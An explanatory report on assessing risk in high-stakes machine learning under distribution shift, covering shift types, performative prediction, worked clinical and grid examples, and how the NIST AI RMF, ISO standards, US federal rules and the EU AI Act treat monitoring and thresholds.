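# Risk assessment frameworks for high-stakes machine learning under distribution shift

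## What is distribution shift, and why does it undermine a risk assessment?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers use to train and test a machine learning model and the data the model receives in use. A machine learning model is a function, fitted to examples, that takes an input, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a prediction, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. Hospitals, banks and carmakers use such models largely because the models scored well on examples the developer held back from training. That score is evidence of how well a model performs under the conditions in which those examples were collected. When conditions change, the score may no longer apply, but the model's predictions look the same as before.

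Statisticians describe the conditions with a probability distribution. Let X be the input and Y the correct answer, or ground truth. The training distribution, P(X, Y), gives the probability of each pairing of input and answer in the setting that supplied the training data. The deployment distribution, Q(X, Y), gives the same probabilities for the setting where the model is used. Textbook machine learning assumes that P and Q are equal. Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020) note in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* that this assumption usually fails for data that arrive in a continuous stream, because the environments that produce the data keep changing.

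Knowing only that P and Q differ is not enough to estimate how well a model will perform after the shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and every dog becomes a cat, while the photographs stay the same. A classifier would then be wrong every time, and nobody could tell from the photographs alone. Work on distribution shift therefore starts by assuming that some part of the distribution stays fixed.

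### What changes and what stays fixed

The joint distribution of an input X and an answer Y can be factored as P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) or as P(X, Y) = P(X | Y) P(Y), where P(Y | X) is the probability of the answer given the input. The main types of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under **covariate shift** the inputs change in frequency, while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same:

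P(X) ≠ Q(X), and P(Y | X) = Q(Y | X).

Suppose someone trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs and then runs it on cartoons. The correct labels are the same, but its training included no drawings. The same chapter describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used donations from university students as its healthy samples. Telling the two groups apart would have been easy because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways besides the disease. The sick and healthy people the test was meant for would not differ so much in these other ways, and the company wasted a good deal of money.

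Under **label shift** the outcomes change in frequency, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same:

P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), and P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y).

Flu in winter is a common example of label shift. More people have flu than in July, but their symptoms are much the same. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a pneumonia model that a developer finishes in August, using training data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is even higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy.

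**Concept shift** is a change in the relation itself:

P(Y | X) ≠ Q(Y | X).

The name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so the right translation of the same word depends on where the speaker lives. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a more serious example, in which a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination would dangerously overestimate them afterwards. The paper calls this "data shift", but the type of shift depends partly on what the model records. If the model has no input for vaccination status, the case fits the definition of concept shift, because two patients with identical inputs now face different odds of dying.

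Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift", and many engineers call any change over time "concept drift". In more careful use, "drift" means distribution shift that develops after deployment. It may be abrupt, as when a hospital replaces its scanners over a weekend, or incremental, as when a traffic camera's lens wears. Souza and colleagues distinguish both from gradual drift, in which old and new conditions coexist while the new ones become more common. Earlier conditions can also return, as they do each flu season.

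The type of shift matters because each type calls for a different correction, and choosing the wrong one does damage. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a model whose only input is cough. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia, but it is much stronger evidence during an epidemic. An analyst who assumes covariate shift treats P(Y | X) as constant and so misses the epidemic. But under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), an analyst can't tell label shift from covariate shift using the data alone.

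Assessors therefore have to use knowledge of how the data came about to decide which kind of shift to assume. If the condition causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms, the natural assumption is label shift; if the inputs cause the outcome, it is covariate shift. The way a study selects its participants also matters. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, show this with simulated scans from which a model estimates tumour volume. If researchers discard noisy images, the mix of images changes but the relationship between image and volume stays the same. If they tend to leave out patients who received a low dose of contrast agent, that relationship changes. A reviewer who did not know why images were excluded could find both datasets equally sound.

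A real change can also fall into more than one category. Suppose a measuring instrument starts to read two units too high. The distribution of readings shifts, and each reading now corresponds to a different true value. Souza and colleagues report an earlier view that such combined changes are rare and perhaps impossible to tackle, but they see no reason to believe that the changes are rare.

### Shift that the model causes

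A model's own predictions also often cause distribution shift, because people respond to them or because someone acts on them. Dive into Deep Learning gives another example, in which a lender notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default, and begins lending based on footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but nobody has become more likely to repay, so both the frequency of Oxfords and their relationship to repayment have changed.

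Researchers use the term performative prediction for cases where a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it forecast. This influence can make a prediction more or less accurate. If a video site expects a visitor to like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, and the visitor watches it. If a navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there, and the road fills with cars.

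In medicine, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, doctors often predict a condition in order to prevent it. If a warning leads to treatment and the patient stays well, the hospital's records show a warning with no illness after it. An auditor who trusts those records will count the model's most useful warnings as errors.

Formally, the deployment distribution becomes a function of the model, written D(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which the developer optimises a model and deployment then shifts the data. The developer needs to know how the model performs on D(θ), but according to *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023), developers cannot observe this until the model is in use.

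Chen and colleagues give the example of a loan score that subtracts 10 points for each unit of debt and adds 5 for each unit of savings. An applicant with $40,000 of debt and $20,000 of savings uses her savings to pay down the debt. Her score rises, although she still owes $20,000 more than she owns. If her chance of repaying has changed as her new figures predict, the lender faces covariate shift. If she has only made her application look better, the relation between the figures and repayment has changed, which is concept shift. The lender cannot tell from the application which has happened. Earlier research on strategic applicants assumed that they only made their applications look better, while Chen and colleagues allow for real improvement.

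Retraining on fresh data is the usual remedy for distribution shift, but it has a weakness when the model itself changes the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a theorem that gives a condition for repeated retraining to converge. Let ε bound how far the data move for a given change in the model's parameters, γ measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measure how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to changes in the data. If ε < γ/β, retraining settles on a single "performatively stable" model, which fresh data give no reason to change. But another model might still do better on the data it would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Data gathered under a model can therefore look reassuring to a risk assessor because the model helped to shape them.

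### Risk, and what a test set measures

Risk has a legal definition and a mathematical one. The European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence defines it in the EU AI Act's *Article 3* as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In machine learning, a loss function L puts a number on how bad a prediction is, and the risk of a model f on a distribution D is its expected loss:

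Risk(f, D) = the average of L(Y, f(X)) over pairs (X, Y) from D.

The two definitions agree if the loss measures harm. They differ when a developer counts every error equally, so that a missed tumour adds as much to the loss as an unnecessary second scan. The resulting score is an error rate, and someone still has to assess how much harm each type of error causes.

Nobody can compute the true risk. Dockès and colleagues observe that it would take seeing all possible patients. The developer therefore averages the loss over n held-out examples:

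estimated risk = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)).

As n grows, this figure approaches Risk(f, P), the risk on the training distribution. A deployment decision requires Risk(f, Q), and the gap between them, Risk(f, Q) − Risk(f, P), does not shrink as the test set grows. Ten times as many X-rays from the same hospital would give a more precise estimate of Risk(f, P) but leave the gap unchanged. A second dataset from elsewhere helps, but it can have the same omissions as the first. Dockès and colleagues warn that if patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will probably be missing from both.

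The estimate carries over when P and Q match, and it can be adjusted when the assessor knows how they differ. Suppose a model errs on 5% of patients under 60 and on 20% of older ones. On a test set with 80% younger patients, its error rate is 8%. If the error rate within each age group stays the same, the overall rate will be 17% in a clinic with 80% older patients, and an assessor who knows the clinic's age mix can calculate that in advance. If the test set had contained no older patients, reweighting could not have produced the 17% figure. A model may still perform well after an unknown shift, but the assessor has no grounds for expecting it to.

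With performative prediction the target moves again, to Risk(f, D(f)), the expected loss on the distribution that the model itself brings about.

### A worked example: the same device, fewer ill patients

Consider a device that raises an alarm for 80% of ill patients (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90% of healthy ones (its specificity). The developer tests it where 10% of patients are ill. A hospital then uses it where 2% are. The chance that an alarm is right follows from Bayes' rule:

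P(ill | alarm) = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% ill | 2% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |
| Share of all predictions that are right | 89.0% | 89.8% |

The share of alarms that are correct has fallen from nearly half in the test to about one in seven in the hospital. The device is the same, and so are its sensitivity and specificity. Lipton and colleagues prove that these two rates stay the same under label shift. A fixed model's output depends on the illness only through the inputs, so if ill patients produce the same inputs as before, the model flags the same share of them. Overall accuracy even rises slightly, because the device classifies healthy patients more accurately than ill ones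 and a larger share of patients are now healthy.

The drop in prevalence can reverse the decision to use the device. Suppose a false alarm does one unit of harm, a missed case does five, and a correct alarm averts the harm of a missed case entirely. At 10% prevalence, the expected loss per 1,000 patients is 20 × 5 + 90 = 190 units with the device and 500 without it. At 2%, the expected loss is 4 × 5 + 98 = 118 units with the device and 100 without it, so the hospital would do better to leave the device switched off.

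A hospital that knows its new rate of illness can correct for it. *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2023) states that, under label shift, Q(Y | X) is proportional to P(Y | X) × Q(Y)/P(Y). The hospital multiplies the old probability of each answer by the ratio of that answer's new frequency to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This correction turns the 47% into 14%. It assumes that only the proportion of ill patients has changed. If the hospital also gets milder cases than those in the test, sensitivity will probably fall, and the true figure could be worse than 14%.

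Published comparisons suggest that such further changes are common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% lost accuracy on external data. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 of AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a skin-lesion competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average success rate across diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on data closer to the variety seen in clinics. Changed proportions of familiar diagnoses cannot explain these drops, because neither AUC nor balanced accuracy depends on prevalence. The images or the diagnoses themselves must have differed, and the skin-lesion data did include some diagnoses that had never appeared in training. Because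 neither measure depends on prevalence, neither reflects the alarm problem, and a device's AUC can stay the same while most of its alarms become false.

### Whose risk, and how high the stakes

A use of machine learning is high-stakes when acting on an error can have serious consequences, but authorities draw the line in different places. The US government looks at the role of the output. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* repeats the federal test, under which a use is "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on matters such as civil rights, access to credit or employment, health and safety, or critical infrastructure. The EU AI Act starts from the area of use. *High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists eight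 such areas, including employment, law enforcement and essential services, with an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm.

American bank supervisors focus on financial risk to the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) bases a model's materiality on its purpose and how much business depends on its output. A model that turns down a handful of borrowers may be immaterial to the bank but have serious consequences for those borrowers. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) would also consider whether anyone can detect the errors and reverse their consequences. They argue that a label such as "healthcare" is not enough to determine this for a particular system.

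Four groups are involved. The developer ("provider" in EU law, "manufacturer" in device law) builds the system and puts it on the market. The deployer, such as a hospital or bank, uses the system in its own work. People in industry often call the deployer the "operator", but in the EU AI Act that term also covers providers, importers and distributors. Regulators set conditions and can intervene. Affected people are the people the predictions are about, such as patients and loan applicants, and they rarely choose the model.

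Distribution shift complicates this division of labour. The developer knows P, the data behind the test. The deployer works with Q but often lacks the staff to analyse it. A regulator may have neither unless someone hands over the data. Affected people sometimes notice an error before anyone else, and Mukundan and colleagues argue that they need an effective opportunity to challenge it. When one organisation is both developer and deployer, as with a bank that builds its own credit model, information is easier to pass along, but the organisation is more tempted to judge its own model leniently.

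### Law, guidance and standards

The rules that assign duties to these groups differ in how binding they are. Binding law, such as the EU AI Act within its scope, creates obligations that authorities can enforce. Supervisory guidance sets out for firms what a supervisor regards as sound practice. Voluntary standards and frameworks describe good practice for anyone who chooses to adopt them. Mukundan and colleagues classify the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as voluntary.

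The line between voluntary and binding documents can blur in practice. In banking, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies state that their 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for departing from it, though a footnote still allows action against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The law firm Davis Polk calls this a deliberate departure from the treatment of the 2011 guidance, which examiners long applied as though it had the force of law. A bank therefore has to know both a document's legal status and how officials use it. Standards can also gain force when a statute refers to them, and the EU AI Act defines a category of "harmonised standards" for this purpose.

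### The three tasks of a framework

A framework for high-stakes models under distribution shift, whatever its legal form, must get people to assess the risk before a model is used, notice changes during use, and act on what they notice.

Assessing risk before deployment means estimating loss on a distribution that nobody has yet fully sampled. If people will change their behavior in response to the model, that distribution does not yet exist. Assessors must therefore state where they expect the system to run and what they expect to stay constant there.

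Change is hard to detect because ground truth is often late, expensive to obtain or missing. Input data are available immediately, but a change in them may be harmless, and concept shift can occur without any visible change in them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI healthcare tools on the register of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper adds that where hospitals do check, clinicians mostly do so manually and from time to time, using averages that can hide a decline in performance for one group of patients.

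Acting requires deciding who may change or stop the system, and on what evidence. The EU AI Act ties monitoring to this step by defining a post-market monitoring system as one meant to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The hospital in the alarm example could raise the alarm threshold, confine the device to a ward where more patients are ill, or stop using it. It helps if the hospital agrees on what evidence would trigger one of these actions before the alarms become unreliable.

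## What do general AI risk frameworks ask of organisations?

General AI risk frameworks describe how an organisation in any industry should find, measure and deal with the risks of its AI systems. The main American framework is NIST's, which Congress called for in a 2020 law. The current version, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is voluntary and covers both developers and deployers. Its first example of how AI differs from ordinary software is that the data behind a system can change, sometimes unexpectedly, and affect how well the system works.

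NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the organisation. Map covers the purpose and setting of a system, Measure covers testing and tracking, and Manage covers decisions about how to respond to risks. The functions contain 72 outcomes, each describing in a sentence or two what a well-run organisation should have in place. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and then Map, but an organisation may choose among the outcomes and take the functions in almost any order.

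A hypothetical grid operator buys a model to forecast electricity demand, or load, for each hour of the next day. The model's inputs are the weather forecast, the calendar and recent load. The operator uses the load forecast to decide which power stations should run, and keeps enough spare generation to cover a shortfall of 5% of load. The developer trained the model on four years of records and reports an average error of 2%. Households in the region are replacing gas boilers with electric heat pumps. The model has no input for heat pumps, so their spread causes concept shift, and a cold evening now brings more load than the model predicts.

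### Before the model runs

Under Govern, the operator assigns responsibility for the model before anything goes wrong. The operator should decide how often to review the model's risks (Govern 1.5), make executives responsible for decisions about those risks (Govern 2.3) and prepare for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers (Govern 6.2). Preparing for a supplier's failure is hard because, NIST warns, a developer may measure risk differently from its customer and may not disclose how. The operator could use the contract to require the developer to report the model's error for each temperature range as well as the 2% average.

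Under Map, the operator writes down what the model is for, where it will run and what its limits are. The record might state that the training data contain no day colder than −12°C and few homes with heat pumps. It should also cover the likelihood and size of each possible harm (Map 5.1), such as wasted fuel if the load forecast is too high, or power cuts, which can follow if it is too low. The organisation should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead. Map is the best chance to catch the heat pump problem early, but only if somebody involved knows how people in the region heat their homes.

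Testing before deployment falls under Measure. Measure 2.3 calls for evidence from "conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", and Measure 2.5 calls for a record of how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. The operator can test the model on data from last winter, but has no data from a winter with twice as many heat pumps. Under Measure 2.5, the operator would therefore have to record that it does not know how large the model's errors will be in such a winter.

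### Monitoring the model in production

Measure 2.4 is the outcome in NIST's framework that most directly addresses distribution shift. Its wording is that the functionality and behaviour of the system and its components "are monitored when in production", without specifying who does the monitoring, how often or against what standard.

NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions, which describes drift in two ways. The note on Measure 2.4, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.4*, describes it as a system no longer meeting the assumptions of its original design. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on that function, describes it as a shift in performance and trustworthiness over time. An operator who watches for broken assumptions would track the number of heat pumps and could raise an alarm before any forecast fails. An operator who watches performance would track forecast errors,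 and would learn of the problem later but waste less time on harmless changes.

The choice of performance measure can hide the problem altogether. Suppose that in a 30-day month the forecast misses by 1.8% of load in 700 hours, and falls short by 9% in 20 cold evening hours. The average error is

(700 × 1.8% + 20 × 9%) ÷ 720 = 2.0%.

This equals the developer's figure, so an operator who monitors only the monthly average sees nothing wrong. An operator who counts the hours when the shortfall exceeded the 5% reserve finds 20 of them, each with a risk of power cuts. Both operators monitor the model in production, and both could report that they had achieved Measure 2.4.

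Under Measure 3.1, the organisation should also have the methods, staff and records to identify "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", partly by comparing intended with actual performance. The operator cannot list unanticipated risks in advance, so in practice it has to look for errors it cannot explain. NIST suggests documenting how performance differs before and after deployment. The operator might also review every error above 4% and ask control-room staff what happened that evening.

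Some forecast errors will be harmless. If the operator publishes its forecast and factories cut consumption when it predicts an expensive peak, load will come in below the forecast because people acted on it. Control-room staff would probably know this, but no one could tell from the error figures alone. Few organisations are likely to review errors this closely, because NIST's March 2026 report on monitoring, AI 800-4, still describes the practice as nascent.

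### When the model fails

Under Manage 2.3, organisations should follow procedures to respond to and recover from a previously unknown risk once they identify it. They therefore have to write the procedures before they know what the risk will be. Suppose several data centres drop off the grid at once during a storm, and load falls by an amount that appears nowhere in the training data. A plan won't mention this event, but it can name the person who takes over the forecasting, the method they use and the people they must call. NIST suggests contingency processes for mission-critical systems, including a way to deactivate the systems.

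Such roles are often unclear. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises what more than 400 participants discussed in May 2026, including gaps in preparedness and response. Among the areas for future work is the division of responsibilities between model developers, deployers and users. In the grid example, the developer and the operator could each assume that the other was investigating. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use in place of "AI". Legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*)

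Under Manage 2.4, an organisation should have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use, and staff should understand who is responsible for doing so. NIST lists circumstances in which this may be necessary, such as when risks exceed the organisation's tolerance or when monitoring reveals an impending risk that nobody can mitigate in time.

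A grid operator cannot work without a forecast, so it needs a fallback. Suppose it still has an older formula with a 3% error in all weather. The formula is less accurate than the model on most days, but on cold evenings the model's 9% error exceeds the reserve, while the formula's error stays within it. The operator would do best to bypass the model below a set temperature and use it the rest of the time. NIST also recommends criteria for bringing a system back into use, which here might be an agreed test on cold evenings.

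Manage 4.1 combines these arrangements in a post-deployment monitoring plan, which also covers user feedback, appeals and overrides, decommissioning and change management. NIST specifies that such plans "are implemented", so writing a plan without carrying it out does not satisfy Manage 4.1. Change management is important here because the obvious fix for the heat pump problem is to retrain the model on recent winters. The retrained model may do better on cold evenings but worse in July, so the operator has to test it as thoroughly as the original.

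### What the organisation must decide for itself

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework does not prescribe risk tolerance, meaning how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. It also leaves the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values" to human judgement, so it does not give a grid operator a figure at which to stop using a model. Under the framework, organisations should follow any limits set by laws or industry rules and define a reasonable tolerance of their own where there are none. NIST concedes that where nobody can settle on a tolerance, the framework may not yet be readily applicable.

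Development and deployment should stop safely when significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. The operator still has to judge whether a 9% shortfall on a cold evening makes harm imminent, but households are the ones who lose power if that judgement is wrong.

The organisation also decides how much of the framework to use. NIST says organisations may borrow as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. A company can adopt only the outcomes it already meets and still say it uses the framework.

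### ISO standards and what a certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describes a similar process in ISO 31000 (2018), its guidelines for managing risk of any kind. An organisation sets the context and its risk criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats the risks, reviewing the results throughout. NIST adapts part of its account of risk from this standard. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the ISO 31000 process to AI. ISO intends both standards as guidance, not as a basis for certification.

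ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and processes an organisation uses to run its AI work. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. NIST compared its own framework with the final draft of the standard and found overlap, matching Govern 1.5, on monitoring and periodic review, to the clauses on AI risk assessment, risk treatment and system impact assessment. An auditor would check that the grid operator had carried out these assessments, kept records and acted on the findings.

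The certificate covers the management system, not the forecasts. An operator that bypasses its model at an error of 5% and another that does so at 15% could both be certified, provided each can justify its criteria and follows them. Certification does not show that a model is accurate, let alone that it will be accurate next winter, but it does show that an outsider has checked the organisation's process for noticing problems. The NIST framework includes no such check. European standards bodies are drafting a separate risk management standard to support the EU AI Act.

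### Binding rules for US federal agencies

Federal agencies have less freedom than private companies. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, requires them to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in decisions about critical infrastructure. The memorandum would probably apply to the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells and transmits electricity in the Pacific Northwest, if it scheduled power based mainly on a model's forecast.

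The agency would have to test the model before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and complete an impact assessment. After deployment, it would have to monitor the model for unforeseen circumstances and for changes in the system, its data or the context of use. This duty covers distribution shift without using the term. The agency would also have to train the staff who use the model and provide human oversight with a suitable fail-safe.

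Agencies had a year to put the practices in place, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply. An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB.

Monitoring a model is voluntary for a private utility under the NIST framework, but the memorandum requires it of federal agencies. Neither document sets a threshold for acceptable error. The agency decides how much error is too much, and one of its own officials decides when an exception is justified.

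### Is the notion of risk too abstract?

In *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022) criticise frameworks that discuss risk only in the abstract. They argue that each assessor then has to specify the risks, so assessments may be incomplete and inconsistent. Assessors may also settle for the harms that are easiest to measure. The paper predates version 1.0 of the NIST framework and criticises earlier impact assessments and draft laws. The criticism also applies to the NIST framework, since two operators who both follow Measure 2.4 can look at the same 720 hours and reach opposite conclusions.

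Tan and colleagues propose an alternative, the Machine Learning System Risk framework, which starts from the ways a system can fail. First-order risks arise from choices in a system's conception, design and implementation. They lead to second-order risks, such as injury, discrimination or financial loss, when the system interacts with the world. For each first-order risk, the paper lists factors that increase or reduce it. Some of these factors lead to the following questions about the grid model.

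| First-order risk | What to examine | Question for the grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Whether relevant metrics exist | Does anyone count shortfalls beyond the reserve? |
| Training and validation data | Similarity to the deployment distribution | How many homes had heat pumps in the training years? |
| Robustness | Handling of unfamiliar inputs | What does the model predict at −20°C, or when the weather feed fails? |
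| Control | Manual overrides | Can staff replace a forecast before power stations receive their schedules? |
| Emergent behaviour | Learning after deployment | Does the model update itself from each day's load? |

An operator who had to answer these questions would almost certainly notice the heat pumps. One of the paper's examples also shows why control belongs on the list. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a property company's automated system kept buying houses after its price forecasts had become inaccurate. It bought more than 6,000, and the company lost over $420 million. A competitor that kept people in charge of the process was relatively unharmed.

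The framework helps an assessor find risks but not estimate them. Tan and colleagues leave estimation to future work and conventional methods. They also suggest that an assessor can safely exclude a second-order risk if the system is not vulnerable to the first-order risk that leads to it. Distribution shift makes this advice doubtful, because a system can become vulnerable after launch. For example, an operator who dismissed robustness problems after ten mild winters would need to reassess them in a harsh one.

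Defenders of general frameworks can argue that flexibility lets one document serve many sectors. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic" so that organisations of all sizes can use it. An error rate of 5% might be dangerous on a power grid and trivial in a film recommender, so any single limit would be wrong for most users. That is a good argument against a universal threshold, but a weaker one against making each organisation commit to its own threshold before deployment and show it to someone outside. NIST does recommend documenting a tolerance (Map 1.5), but this is voluntary. The framework from Tan and colleagues also covers all sectors and contains no thresholds, yet it is far more specific about where to look for risks. General frameworks could therefore be more specific than NIST's without losing their breadth.

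### Profiles and the revision of the framework

NIST adds detail through profiles, which apply the framework to a particular sector or technology. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) gives examples that suit the grid model well: plant monitoring systems that people check for changes in the environment "outside verified regions of validity", and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully in adverse conditions while alerting human supervisors.

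For the grid model, the verified region might be the range of temperatures and heat pump numbers that the tests covered. Degrading gracefully might mean that the operator holds more spare generation as conditions move away from that range. The concept note sets no such rules. In it, NIST announces the profile and invites operators, developers and others to contribute. NIST has also set up a "community of interest" to collect their views. At the end of September 2026, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the institute's renamed topic page on AI, still directed readers to the concept note.

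The main framework is also under revision. According to NIST, the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Measure 2.4, Measure 3.1 and the three Manage outcomes on failure mention none of these subjects, so the instruction gives no reason to expect them to change.

Meanwhile, infrastructure operators are adopting AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, that few guardrails have emerged, and that mistakes will become harder and more expensive to reverse. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. On the hypothetical grid, these workers may include the last ones who know how to use the older formula.

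## What does EU law require of developers and deployers?

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside assessment under the product laws in the Act's Annex I, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as university admissions or the ranking of emergency calls. Developers have most of the duties, but deployers have some too. An amendment of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) combines the old and new wording in one text.

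Suppose the duties already apply, and a company sells software that reads transcripts of emergency calls and ranks them by urgency. Ambulance dispatchers work down the list. The developer trained the software on three years of calls from four cities, and in tests it ranked 3% of life-threatening calls too low. A year after launch, a new synthetic opioid reaches one of the cities. Callers report that a friend is asleep and snoring and won't wake up. In the training data, those words usually meant the person was drunk, but now they often mean an overdose. This is concept shift, because the same words should now get a different urgency ranking.

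### Risk management and "reasonably foreseeable" risks

Article 9 requires the developer to manage risk throughout the system's life, in four steps. The developer identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates their size, evaluates any further risks found in post-market monitoring data, and adopts measures to address the risks it has identified. The residual risk, for each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". Article 9 does not specify who makes this judgement, but since the duty falls on the developer, the developer judges first.

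The developer must also set metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance and test the system against them before launch. The Act is stricter here than NIST's framework, which only recommends that an organisation document its tolerance for risk, but the Act gives no figures for the thresholds. One developer could set a limit of 4% on the share of life-threatening calls ranked too low and another could set 10%, as long as each can show that its limit suits the system's intended purpose.

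The Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems", but it does not define "reasonably foreseeable" itself. The natural reading is objective, so the test is what a careful developer would have expected, regardless of what the actual developer thought of.

New drugs, epidemics and heatwaves change what callers report, so anyone who knows emergency medicine would expect such a change eventually, even though no developer could have named the opioid in advance. An assessor who describes the risk as "familiar words come to mean something more serious" would therefore find it foreseeable, while one who describes it as "this drug" would not. The Act has no rule on how broadly to describe a risk, so two assessors could disagree about whether the developer should have prepared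 for this one.

Risks that nobody foresaw can still enter the process later. Once monitoring reveals the overdoses, they become a known risk, and the developer has to address it the next time it goes through the steps. Article 9 covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information, so it would not cover a shortage of ambulances.

### Data that suit the setting of use

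Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect, as far as that purpose requires, the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. In the terms of the first section, the training distribution P should resemble the deployment distribution Q. A developer who wants to sell the emergency software in a fifth city, where many callers speak a regional dialect, would need data that include that dialect.

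The developer must also record its assumptions about what the data measure and identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance. For the emergency software, the developer might assume that the urgency recorded after each call reflects the patient's true condition. An assessor would want to know if dispatchers often closed calls without learning what was wrong, because the recorded urgency could then be inaccurate.

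Under Article 42, authorities must presume that a system meets the requirement about settings if its developer has trained and tested it on data that reflect the specific setting. Neither article sets a date after which the data become too old. The calls from the four cities were representative when the developer collected them, and the arrival of the opioid does not by itself oblige the developer to collect new ones.

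Article 26 gives deployers a matching duty to ensure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, a call centre can control the quality of its transcripts but not which drugs people take.

### Declared accuracy and feedback loops

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and the developer must declare the accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could change the expected accuracy. The 3% figure would therefore appear in the instructions, ideally with a warning that it comes from four cities over three years.

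High-risk systems must also be designed and developed so that they "perform consistently" in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Suppose the share of life-threatening calls that the software ranks too low rises from 3% to 8%. On one reading, the developer has broken this rule because performance is no longer consistent. On another, Article 15 concerns only design and development, so a developer who built the system with proper care has complied even if conditions later change. The first reading fits the rest of the Act better, because Article 72 requires the developer to keep checking after launch that the system complies, which would have little point if careful design were enough to guarantee compliance permanently.

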